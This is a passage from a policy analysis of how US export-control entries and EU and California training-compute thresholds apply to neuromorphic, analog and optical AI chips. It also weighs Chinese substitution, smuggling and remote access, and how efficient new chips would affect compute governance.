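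Only part of this is still in force. In *The Commerce Control List*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as it stood on August 12, 2026, the line for neural network chips is empty and the entry for hybrid computers is gone. Entry 4A004 remains, still without a minimum performance, and now has definitions:

- A systolic array computer lets its user control the flow and modification of data at the level of individual logic gates.
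- A neural computer imitates one or more neurons, and its hardware can change the weights and the number of connections between its parts in response to earlier data.
- An optical computer represents data with light, and its logic elements depend on "directly coupled optical devices".

These definitions don't match how engineers use the same words. Google's TPU contains a systolic array, but its users can't rearrange it gate by gate, so it doesn't seem to fit the first definition. Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker can learn on the chip and fit the second definition well. NorthPole runs weights trained elsewhere, which makes it a doubtful case. A photonic processor that turns light back into electrical signals after every layer is also doubtful, because its optical parts may not count as directly coupled.

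A machine that does fit needs a license on national security grounds for destinations that include China. Entry 4A004 also covers components specially designed for such machines, so it can apply to chips as well as finished computers. A separate entry, 3A001.a.6, which also has no minimum speed, covers optical chips that process signals and combine an internal laser, a light detector and waveguides (channels that guide light across a chip).

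An exporter who is unsure can ask BIS to classify a product. The agency usually keeps its answers confidential, so the public may not learn how it has classified a particular analog or spiking chip.

### How entry 3A090 scores a chip

The main US control on AI chips is entry 3A090, which dates from October 2022. It relies on a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

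MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each MAC as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added. If it supports several number formats, the highest score counts. Speed gained by skipping zeros is excluded.

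Multiplying speed by bit length makes different formats comparable, because a digital accelerator's speed roughly doubles when the number of bits halves. The H100's listed peak of 3,958 trillion operations per second applies only when half the weights are zero. Otherwise it performs 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, for a score of 15,832. At 16 bits its speed halves, so its score hardly changes.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. The area includes only logic dies (individual pieces of silicon) made with non-planar transistors. These transistors rise above the surface of the silicon, and manufacturers adopted them at around 16 nanometers. The H100's die measures about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.

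| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Chips that nobody designed or marketed for data centers come under the entry only if they score at least 4,800.

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second, or 500 trillion MACs, scores 2 × 500 × 4 = 4,000 if it uses 4-bit numbers, which is below the main threshold of 4,800. With 8-bit numbers at the same speed, it scores 8,000, well above the threshold.

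The 4-bit chip may still be controlled. If its maker sells it for data centers and builds it as a 600-square-millimeter die with non-planar transistors, its density is 6.7 and paragraph a.2 applies. If the die is 800 square millimeters instead, its density is 5.0 and paragraph b.1 applies. The density tests therefore cover much of what a low bit length would otherwise exempt.

These tests work less well for chips made with older processes. Mythic plans to make its analog chip at 28 nanometers, where transistors are normally planar. If a product contained only planar transistors, its applicable area would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. BIS presumably intended only the 4,800 test to apply to older chips, but the formula leaves this unclear.

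A package that combines old and new silicon has the opposite problem. Suppose it scores 2,000 in total and contains a 100-square-millimeter digital die with non-planar transistors and a 400-square-millimeter analog die with planar ones. Only the digital die counts toward the area, so the density is 20, when it would be 4 if both dies counted. This overstates the density of the analog design, which could then face the stricter paragraph.

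Most of today's unconventional chips have too little processing power to fall under 3A090, even if its wording clearly covered spikes and analog signals. If Loihi 2's 33.9 trillion operations per second use 8-bit numbers, the chip scores about 271. Mythic's M1076 would score about 200 on the same assumption. Both are far below 1,600.

A test of single chips does not measure the total performance a customer could get by combining many small ones. In November 2026 BIS adopted a control that adds up performance across a data center. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies when a facility, or a group of linked facilities, gives companies headquartered in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The control covers only hardware that other entries already restrict, so it would not reach a facility made up entirely of low-scoring chips.

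### How analog units dropped out of the text

The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, covered unconventional chips in detail. It had separate paragraphs for processors that execute instructions, other digital units, and analog or multi-level units. It scored analog units by multiplying their trillions of operations per second by 8, regardless of precision. An analog chip that performed 1,000 trillion operations per second therefore scored 8,000.

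Technical notes defined a basic computing unit by its inputs, stored weights and outputs. Their examples were artificial neurons, photonic units, memristors (devices whose resistance stores a value) and spiking units. The notes also based the operation count on the number of inputs and weights that a unit combined each time it updated its output. The examples show that the drafters had considered most of the designs said to escape the rules.

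The 2022 entry also applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, so it would have excluded many analog chips with slower connections, however fast their arithmetic was.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced all four of these scoring paragraphs with simpler ones. The new text widened the entry by dropping the connection-speed requirement. But it also dropped the paragraph on analog units, and now applied to integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units".

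BIS said in general terms that it wanted to simplify the calculations. Companies had complained that only a few specialists could understand the 2022 rule, and that others might cancel lawful sales to be safe. BIS rejected the first complaint but agreed to make the rule clearer. It also consulted its technical advisory committees about the scoring. Simplification is a plausible reason for removing the analog paragraph, since hardly anyone was exporting powerful analog chips, but we can't tell from this whether BIS meant to exempt them.

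The current entry is ambiguous about whether analog arithmetic counts. One of its notes lists neural processors and in-memory processors among the chips it covers, alongside GPUs and TPUs, and a related list of integrated circuits includes optical ones. But an in-memory or neural processor can be fully digital, as NorthPole is, so these examples don't prove that analog arithmetic counts. Examples in notes also usually illustrate an entry without removing any of its conditions.

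A better argument for coverage is that most analog AI chips, including the M1076 and MEGATRON, also contain digital processors. They therefore have at least one digital processing unit, and the TPP formula adds up "all processing units on the integrated circuit", without limiting the total to digital ones. On this reading, the analog array counts if the chip also contains a digital processor. The opening words could also be read as limiting the whole calculation to digital units. Both readings are reasonable, so companies would benefit from a published answer.

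Another entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain restricted chips. It expressly includes analog and hybrid computers, but only those containing a chip that meets the limits in 3A090.

The phrase "digital processing units" was still in the text in August 2026, and the wording probably had not changed by December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. The four main changes described in its summary concern remote access, five additional countries, chip factories and the repeal of an earlier worldwide licensing rule, and none of them affects how 3A090 defines or scores a chip.

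### What bit length means for an analog signal

Even if analog units count, somebody has to assign them a bit length. A digital multiplier receives numbers with a fixed number of bits, but an analog array multiplies a voltage or pulse duration by a conductance, and none of these quantities has a bit length. An engineer could base the bit length on the number of bits that enter the first data converter, the number of levels the memory cells can store, or the accuracy of the result.

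A chip's score can fall above or below the 4,800 threshold depending on whether it is calculated from nominal or effective precision. IBM's speech chips performed about as well as software with 4.2-bit weights. If a chip with that effective precision accepted 8-bit inputs and performed 1,000 trillion operations per second, it would score 8,000 by its nominal precision and 4,200 by its effective precision.

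BIS has already dealt with a similar problem for data converters. Entry 3A001 restricts fast converters according to their resolution. A note defines resolution as the number of bits in the digital output, not the effective number of bits, which accounts for noise. If BIS treated analog processors the same way, it would count their nominal precision. Inspectors could read that figure from a data sheet, but a noisy chip would score higher than its useful performance deserved.

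The formula also assumes that speed and precision trade off as they do in digital chips. IBM's speech chip represents an input by the length of a pulse, so the largest 4-bit value takes 15 units of time and the largest 8-bit value takes 255, or 17 times as long. If a chip of this type performed 1,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and spent nearly all of its time on pulses, it would perform about 59 trillion at 8 bits. It would score 4,000 at 4 bits and about 470 at 8 bits. BIS uses the highest score, so the chip would be rated at 4,000, but that number would be a poor guide to how it compared with a GPU on high-precision work.

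The October 2022 rule avoided these questions by multiplying every analog unit's speed by 8. This was crude because it treated a 3-bit array like an 8-bit one, but anybody could apply it.

### A default that ignores how the chip computes

Another part of 3A090 depends mainly on how a chip is made. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories and packaging companies new procedures for checking what they make. When one of these companies exports an advanced logic chip (broadly, one made at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors), the chip is presumed to fall under 3A090.a and to be meant for data centers.

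In the August 2026 version, the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed two main ways to overcome the presumption. An approved or authorized designer could certify the chip's TPP and performance density. Alternatively, the factory or an approved packaging company could certify that the finished product contained fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory used beside AI processors, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

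A factory can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors its process fits into each square millimeter. It doesn't need to know whether the transistors handle pulses, currents or ordinary binary numbers. If the result is too high, it can examine the design files for a better estimate. The same test would therefore apply to a spiking chip and a GPU made in the same process.

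The November rule left some designers who are neither approved nor authorized with fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. This lets BIS examine unfamiliar designs without first deciding how to count their operations. It does not cover analog chips made in older factories, and its effect depends on control over advanced factories.

### Thresholds that count training operations

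Training thresholds apply to models, regardless of which chips a developer uses. The EU AI Act sets its systemic-risk threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, sets a threshold of 10^26 and also counts integer operations. Kashif and colleagues also cite a 2023 US executive order with a reporting threshold of 10^26, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

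For an ordinary language model, developers can estimate the total without knowing anything about the chips:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and learning from the result takes about twice as many operations as that. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one. An optical or analog machine that trained the same model by the same method would carry out the same mathematics, so the estimate would not change.

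The EU AI Act defines a floating-point operation as one that involves floating-point numbers, which computers store as digits and an exponent. Integers are not floating-point numbers, and neither are the currents or beams of light that analog chips compute with. A developer might therefore argue that training on an analog chip involves no countable operations. California's law also counts integer operations, which removes the problem for low-precision digital chips but not for analog ones.

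This matters less in practice because developers still train most models for unconventional chips on ordinary hardware, where a regulator could count the operations in the usual way. Running a finished model on an unconventional chip doesn't reduce the number of operations used to train it, and training thresholds don't count inference on any chip.

### Counting pulses, light and oscillations

If unconventional chips begin to train large models, regulators will have to choose between counting physical events and counting the equivalent digital operations. The small layer from the first section, with inputs of 5 and 6 and two outputs, shows how much these counts can differ. A digital chip performs four MACs, or eight operations. A chip using the simple spiking scheme sends 11 pulses and adds a weight to each output for every pulse, which makes 22 additions.

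With inputs of 0 and 1, the spiking chip sends one pulse and performs two additions, while an ordinary digital chip still performs eight operations. The number of operations the spiking chip physically performs can therefore be higher or lower than the digital count, even though both chips compute the same result. For conventional networks converted to spikes, counting the equivalent multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) would give a more stable measure, but a network designed for spikes from the start might have no obvious digital equivalent.

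Optical chips raise a different issue because light passing through a fixed surface can perform the equivalent of a million multiplications without any part of the device switching. A count of switching events would be zero, which would be useless for regulation. Multiplying the number of inputs by the number of outputs and by the number of times light passes through gives a sensible equivalent. Mead used much the same approach for his silicon retina.

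Operations are hardest to count in oscillator machines. In a fully connected group of 16,384 oscillators, each responds to all the others, giving about 268 million interactions at any moment. A digital simulation calculates these interactions at every time step, so it evaluates about 27 billion over 100 steps and about 268 billion over 1,000. A physical machine changes continuously rather than in steps, so its equivalent count depends on how finely someone chooses to simulate it.

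A regulator could fix a standard step size, or base the count on the digital simulation that needs the fewest operations to reach a given accuracy. Either method would leave the count open to dispute, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, but an error of that size would matter only for models near a threshold.

### Are compute thresholds "inapplicable"?

Kashif and colleagues call compute thresholds "inapplicable" to neuromorphic hardware, because floating-point operations don't describe work done with sparse pulses. They expect export controls to miss such chips for the same reason.

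This is too strong as a description of US law. Kashif and colleagues discuss neither 3A090, which lists neural processors, nor 4A004, which names neural computers. The export rule they cite is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now repealed.

Their argument also treats energy savings as if they reduced the amount of computation. They estimate from "synaptic events" that NorthPole performs about a hundredth as many operations as an H100 for comparable accuracy, though they acknowledge that nobody reported equivalent operation counts directly. But the transformer that NorthPole ran needs about the same number of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) on any chip. Cutting a chip's energy per MAC to a thousandth would not lower its total processing performance (TPP), and a training run on it would still reach 10^25 operations.

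Kashif and colleagues are more persuasive about systems that keep learning after their release. A training compute threshold is easiest to apply when training ends. A neuromorphic device that continually changes its weights has no final total of training compute, and two copies of the device may develop differently. Loihi, which can learn while in use, is a better example than NorthPole.

Developers of ordinary models also keep training them after release, so the problem isn't unique to neuromorphic chips. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its compute threshold. A company can record how many operations its data center used to update a model. Training is harder to measure when it happens on thousands of devices in the field, because each device would have to keep its own records.

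For this, Kashif and colleagues propose a weight-change ratio:

ratio = weights changed during a period / total weights

If a device has 1 million weights and changes 20,000 of them in an hour, the ratio for that hour is 2 percent. A steady, low ratio would suggest that the model was mostly fixed, and a sudden rise could prompt an inspection. Developers could publish the ratio without revealing the weights. It would be a useful warning, but it doesn't measure how much a model can do, because a small change to a few important weights may matter more than a large change to many others.

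Their other proposal is to make manufacturers publish the energy a chip uses for each result on a standard test. They cite about 0.0025 millijoules for Loihi 2 to recognize a handwritten digit and 10 to 30 millijoules for GPUs of similar accuracy, a difference of 4,000 to 12,000 times. Publishing these figures would help buyers compare small devices, but it would be a misleading measure of risk, because the energy per result falls as chips get better, and a chip's efficiency at recognizing digits is almost no guide to its ability to run a frontier model.

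They also recommend that governance distinguish between hardware designs, for instance by whether weights stay fixed, and that manufacturers build secure logs into chips. These measures would complement counts of operations without making those counts useless for chips now on sale.

### Gaps that new wording can close

A gap in a definition is easier to fix than a failure of the underlying control, and BIS could close this gap with language it has already written. It could add analog and optical units back to 3A090, assign them a fixed bit length as it did in 2022, and specify how to treat chips with no die area that counts. It could also publish guidance on chips that combine analog arrays with digital processors.

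The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change export controls quickly. It rewrote the scoring in entry 3A090 a year after introducing it. On February 14, 2025, it corrected the entry, less than a month after publishing the rule on chip factories. The remote-access rule of November 2026 took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. BIS maintains that a 2018 law allows it to impose controls without proposing them first, and it often asks for comments afterward.

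Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also change the threshold in response to technical developments, including more efficient hardware, and designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations. Changing the definition of a floating-point operation would be harder, because the definition is part of the Act itself. In California, the legislature would have to amend the threshold.

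Quick amendments don't recover chips that a company has already shipped. BIS gave a similar reason in 2023 for not having delayed its first rule by six months, saying that Chinese buyers could have used the time to acquire important equipment and build up stocks. Detailed definitions are also burdensome. The 2022 rule drew 43 public responses on 78 topics, and many concerned complexity. Restoring a long list of unusual computing units would create work for every exporter to guard against chips that hardly anyone can buy yet.

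Some problems would remain however carefully regulators wrote the rules. US law would not control a chip that China designed, made and sold at home without American technology. A threshold of 10^25 operations would miss dangerous models if developers found a way to reach the same abilities with a hundredth of the operations. Better algorithms could make that possible on ordinary GPUs too, and counting operations correctly on chips that compute with pulses or light would not prevent it.

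## What a chip that worked would do to compute governance

Suppose a new chip had a large, lasting advantage over GPUs on complete frontier workloads, and customers could buy it in volume. The damage to compute governance would depend on which resources the chip saved. A chip that uses a hundredth of the energy of a GPU may still cost as much, take up as much silicon and need the same scarce memory, and governments have more control over silicon and memory than over electricity.

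### Who could make the chip

Mainstream accelerators need three things that few companies can supply: advanced logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging to connect them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's HBM and of the leading type of packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced logic. It also found that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 to 63 percent between early 2024 and late 2025, while the share spent on logic dies stayed at 13 or 14 percent.

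A new chip therefore avoids the tightest bottleneck only if it changes how a system stores its weights. An optical chip that multiplies with light but reads its weights from external memory would need about as much fast memory as a GPU of the same speed. An in-memory design could do without most of that memory, but it would still need somewhere to keep a language model's key-value cache.

Old factories can also make in-memory designs. *A 28 nm 576K RRAM-based computing-in-memory macro featuring hybrid programming* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an array from Tsinghua University that performs 2.82 trillion operations per second per square millimeter. On paper, about 700 square millimeters of it, less than the area of the H100's die, would match the H100's 8-bit peak. This comparison favors the array because it leaves out the rest of the chip and ignores differences in precision.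 Capacity is a bigger problem, because the array has only about 576,000 cells. Even with one weight in each cell, a model with 70 billion weights would fill some 120,000 arrays.

| Design | Process | Where the weights are |
|---|---|---|
| Euclyd's digital chip | 8 nm, later 2 nm | Fast memory in the package |
| Mythic's Vanguard | 28 nm analog, 5 nm digital | Flash cells on the chip |
| IBM's NorthPole | 12 nm | Ordinary memory on the chip |
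| IBM and Micron's prototype | 14 nm | Stacked flash bonded to the chip |
| Tsinghua's array | 28 nm | Resistive cells on the chip |

SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, mass-produces 7-nanometer chips. If process node were the only constraint, it could make everything in the table except Euclyd's later chip and the digital half of Mythic's Vanguard. Mythic could probably move that half to an older process, though it would lose some efficiency.

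Few unconventional chips have reached volume production, so nobody can say with much confidence how long that takes. Google, which was its own customer, needed 15 months for its first TPU, and Euclyd expects about two years between its first chip and full racks. Huawei presented LogicFolding, a way of stacking layers of logic circuits, in 2026, and Epoch AI reports that Huawei's first AI chip to use it will arrive in 2030.

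Manufacturing accounts for little of the delay. Epoch AI assumes that factories make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package them about 8 weeks before. Most of the time goes into redesign, testing, software and learning to make the chip reliably. Two to four years from a working prototype to volume production seems a reasonable estimate for a digital design in an existing process, and five or more for one with new devices. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments periodically revisit which technologies they control, and even two years would be enough time for such a review.

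### The argument that China can substitute

US controls aim at the most advanced manufacturing equipment, chips and memory. If an unconventional chip performed well at 28 nanometers, China could build its AI industry on factories it already has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will invest where American controls are weak or absent, and gives neuromorphic computing as an example. It points out that Chinese firms came to lead in electric cars without mastering combustion engines.

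The same paper describes how IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography in the 1980s because optical lithography seemed close to its limits. CSIS uses this example to warn that the expected path can change. But optical lithography kept improving and X-ray lithography did not replace it, so the example supports the skeptics at least as well.

Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua professor and a vice chairman of China's semiconductor association, has argued most directly for substitution. Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert* translates a November 2025 speech in which he urged China to "decisively abandon the U.S. technological route". He proposed bonding 14-nanometer logic to 18-nanometer DRAM, computers' ordinary working memory, and said the result could match Nvidia's 4-nanometer chips and use 85 percent less energy than traditional designs. In an article that month, Wei (2025) conceded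 that China still falls short in original, foundational innovation.

Tom's Hardware replied in *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* that there is no evidence such a chip exists or that China could build it. Wei claimed 120 trillion operations per second on 60 watts, or 2 trillion per watt. Nvidia's B200 manages 8.33 trillion per watt with 4-bit numbers, but Wei did not say what precision his figure assumed. If he meant 16-bit numbers, the B200's figure would be roughly 2.1 trillion, and the two chips would be about equally efficient. Even then, it would take around 20 of Wei's chips to match the speed of one B200.

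Other Chinese programs depart further from conventional chip design and are further from a product. Jiang quotes Zou Weiwen, director of the photonic computing laboratory in Shanghai, calling the technology "an important pathway for achieving breakthroughs in computing power". His laboratory is still working on chip architectures, optical components and algorithms. In October 2025 Peking University announced an analog chip that its designers said could offer 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of digital processors at the same precision. According to Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip*, the team tested it on communications problems such as inverting matrices, which is a different task from running a language model.

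The largest Chinese effort is quite conventional. Huawei says it has designed 381 chips in six years by following what it calls the Tau Scaling Law, an approach that reduces the time a system spends moving and processing data when Huawei can't shrink its transistors. An analyst at the research firm IDC told Fortune (2026) that the law summarizes existing industry trends but may help China get around its manufacturing limits.

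### What still holds China back

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Its figure for Nvidia is 23 million. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

HBM has been the main limit for some time, as Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argued in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimated that China would make enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 H100-class chips, while Epoch AI's estimate supports only about 240,000 of Huawei's newest model. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, also depends on American and Japanese equipment.

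Huawei has partly worked around the shortage. About half of its 2026 chips use slower memory and specialize in processing prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip reads.

Yield, the share of chips that work, is another limit. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die. With 0.2 defects per square centimeter, 26 percent of dies measuring 665 square millimeters would work, and 45 percent of dies measuring 400. Huawei made a reduction of this size between its 2025 and 2026 designs, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. A 28-nanometer chip would benefit from a mature process, but new kinds of memory cell would bring defects of their own.

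Software would delay the maker of an unconventional chip even more than it delays Huawei, whose tools are already less mature than Nvidia's. Even if the chip were ten times as fast as an H100, its maker would also have to ship 2.3 million units to match the computing power Nvidia will produce in 2026. That is more AI chips than Huawei will make in total that year.

These limits make it unlikely that an unconventional chip will offset US controls in the next few years. They would be much weaker if someone developed a 28-nanometer chip that held a frontier model and needed little HBM. China's memory shortage would then matter far less, and yield, software and volume would slow its manufacturers without stopping them.

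### Who gains when compute gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of what happens next. A developer spends an amount of money i on training. The money buys b operations, and the operations produce a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips improve f_h, the conversion of money into operations, and better algorithms improve f_a, the conversion of operations into performance. Either improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that each developer gets a better model for the same money. Pilz and his coauthors adapted both ideas from *Social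 and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data.

Suppose a dollar buys 2 × 10^18 useful operations, and some dangerous capability appears in models trained with 10^26. A new chip then makes operations 100 times cheaper:

| Spending on training | Operations before | Operations after |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^29 |
| $10 million | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^27 |
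| $100,000 | 2 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^25 |

Before the new chip, only the largest developer could reach the capability. Afterward, the middle developer can too, while the largest has moved on to models that nobody could train before. Each developer still has 100 times as much compute as the next largest.

The access effect matters more when extra performance adds little. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost no room to improve and everyone else caught up. The effect also matters more when harm depends on an absolute level of ability. If a model trained with 10^26 operations could help someone design a pathogen, a better model in a leading laboratory would protect people only if it were also useful for defense. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favor the attacker.

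The performance effect matters more in direct competition, such as financial trading, where a small lead can win most of the profit. It can also help defenders in computer security if the best models find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.

The leading developers would probably pull further ahead at first. They raise their spending faster than others. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. They can also place the largest orders for a scarce new chip, or design one for their own use. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers would address the most severe risks "at least for a time", because those developers usually discover dangerous capabilities first.

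At the recent growth rate of 49 percent a year in performance per dollar, compute takes 11.5 years to become 100 times cheaper. A new chip could shorten that to the time its manufacturer needed to expand production.

### A training run on a hundredth of the energy

This example uses a training run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, on hardware that performs 5 × 10^11 useful operations per joule, about what an H100 achieves at 35 percent of its 16-bit peak.

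10^26 / (5 × 10^11) = 2 × 10^14 joules

Spread over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, this is about 23 megawatts for the chips alone. A hundredfold gain reduces it to 0.23 megawatts. The new chip could achieve this by doing the same work on less power, or by doing more work on the same power:

| | H100 | Same speed, 1/100 of the power | 100 times the speed, same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 33,000 | 33,000 | 330 |
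| Watts per chip | 700 | 7 | 700 |
| Total power | 23 MW | 0.23 MW | 0.23 MW |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 520 million | 520 million | 520 million |

A developer using the slower version would need 33,000 chips, and few suppliers could fill that order without noticing, but with the faster version, the chips for a frontier-scale run would fit in a few server racks.

The slower chip also might not make the run much cheaper. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 2 × 10^14 joules of electricity costs about $4.4 million. If an H100 costs $25,000 and lasts four years, using 33,000 of them for 100 days costs about $56 million. Cutting the electricity bill by 99 percent would therefore lower the total by only about 7 percent, though the owner would also save on cooling and buildings. To have a large effect on access, the chip has to be cheap for the work it does, which can't be determined from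 an energy figure alone.

### How each instrument would change

Such a chip would weaken detection by power use the most. The 0.23-megawatt run at California's threshold would use about 5,600 kilowatt-hours per day. Ansari gives a figure of about 3,600 per day for training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, so the run would draw only about 1.6 times as much power as a past research project. Ansari also found no published study of how often other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, is mistaken for AI training when power use is monitored.

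Inspectors could probably still find the largest runs by their power use, though. A developer that kept using 23 megawatts could perform 10^28 operations in the same 100 days, and competition would push leading companies to do so. But inspectors would no longer be able to detect runs at today's scale.

For export controls, where the chip is made matters more than how efficient it is. If an American company or an allied factory made it, governments could restrict it once their definitions covered it, and each chip they withheld would deny the buyer more computing power. Both versions of the example chip have a TPP about 44 times the new US limit on remote access. If the chip were made in China by a Chinese company, the US government could restrict little besides the equipment and materials used to make it.

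Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that in 2027 the United States will have about six times as much compute as Chinese firms can use. A chip that gave China alone six times as much computing power from each wafer could close that gap. A chip that saved only electricity would leave China about as short of chips as before.

Reporting thresholds would still apply, but more developers would cross them, and regulators would have to choose between supervising many more companies and raising the threshold. Checking the reports would also become harder. Ansari notes that the existing rules rely on developers' own figures and provide no independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies' billing records can help, but a developer that needs only 330 chips might buy them instead of renting. Software that recognizes AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic has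 reached 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings, but it would need retraining on the new hardware's patterns.

Treaty verification would depend heavily on which version of the chip was built. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would require monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100s. A single chip of the faster version would be about six times that limit, so inspectors would have to track individual chips. If the chip could be made with older manufacturing processes, they would also have many more factories to watch.

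Some verification proposals would put a meter on the chip itself. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop such meters and another 4 years to deploy them widely, so a new kind of chip could reach the market first. The meters might also be poorly suited to the new chip. One design uses 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, which is less than 1 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors but would be up to 40 percent of a chip with a billion. Another design puts a separate guard processor between the chip and the outside world. This could suit optical and analog chips better because it monitors the data going in and out, but it would still need a way to convert that data into a count of operations.

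### If the chip only runs finished models

Most challenger chips are designed for inference, so they would leave conventional training runs as visible as they are now. They would still matter, because what someone can do with a model also depends on how many copies they can run.

Suppose a model performs 2 × 10^11 operations for each token. At the efficiency in the training example, a token takes 0.4 joules, so 0.23 megawatts produces about 575,000 tokens per second, enough to run 11,500 copies at 50 tokens per second each. With a hundredfold gain in efficiency, the same power would run more than a million copies. Whoever ran them would need the model's weights but would not have to train it, and some developers publish their weights.

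Inference has also become part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and a training program then adjusts the weights to favor the successful ones. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference. If it takes 80 percent of the energy, and a new chip cuts that part a hundredfold while GPUs do the rest, the formula for overall gain gives

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) = 4.8

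The whole run would then use about a fifth as much energy. The inference chips would need new weights as the model improved. Flash cells that survive 100,000 rewrites might last long enough, because a system can collect many attempts between updates. But writing billions of cells each time could be slow.

An inference chip would therefore weaken controls on the use of AI more than controls on training. It would also suit China's present position. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that Chinese analysts see room for affordable AI services on domestic chips, while frontier training faces more difficulty.

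Governments could respond by supervising access to models as well as hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes combining training thresholds with limits on what users may ask of a model and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. Such measures work only while someone accountable hosts the model, so they would not affect a person running published weights on privately owned chips.

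### Threats that arrive sooner

Smuggling already weakens export controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China, about 65 times the power of the 23-megawatt cluster. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping there. Some of those servers contain no AI chips, and goods that pass through third countries always produce some mismatch. But many of the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost several hundred thousand dollars each, which is hard to explain without AI chips. The paper puts the value visible in public data at $11 billion or more for 2026.

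Remote access requires no smuggling. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) called the cloud a path of least resistance for restricted companies. It also reported an estimate that a new licensing policy would let China legally buy almost a million H200s, about 30 times the number of chips in the example. The November 2026 rule restricts some remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a license.

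Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States enforced its rules on remote access and smuggling and also ended H200 licenses, its compute lead in 2027 would grow from 6-fold to 12-fold. Ordinary enforcement could thus double that lead within about a year. By 2030, Chinese production of mostly conventional chips becomes the largest uncertainty, and the lead under strict enforcement could be from 5-fold to 17-fold.

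Better algorithms are the closest existing parallel to such a chip. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, a hundredfold saving takes five years. Better algorithms require no new factory and run on every GPU already in use, including smuggled ones. Chatham House points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a competitive model at much lower cost despite restrictions on its hardware.

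| Route around controls | Scale | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling and remote access | About a twofold change in the US lead, together with H200 sales | Now |
| Better algorithms | A hundredfold saving in about five years, at the rate for image recognition | Now, and growing |
| Conventional Chinese chips | 880,000 H100 equivalents from Huawei in 2026 | Increasingly toward 2030 |
| Unconventional chips | No frontier use yet | Two to five years or more after a convincing prototype |

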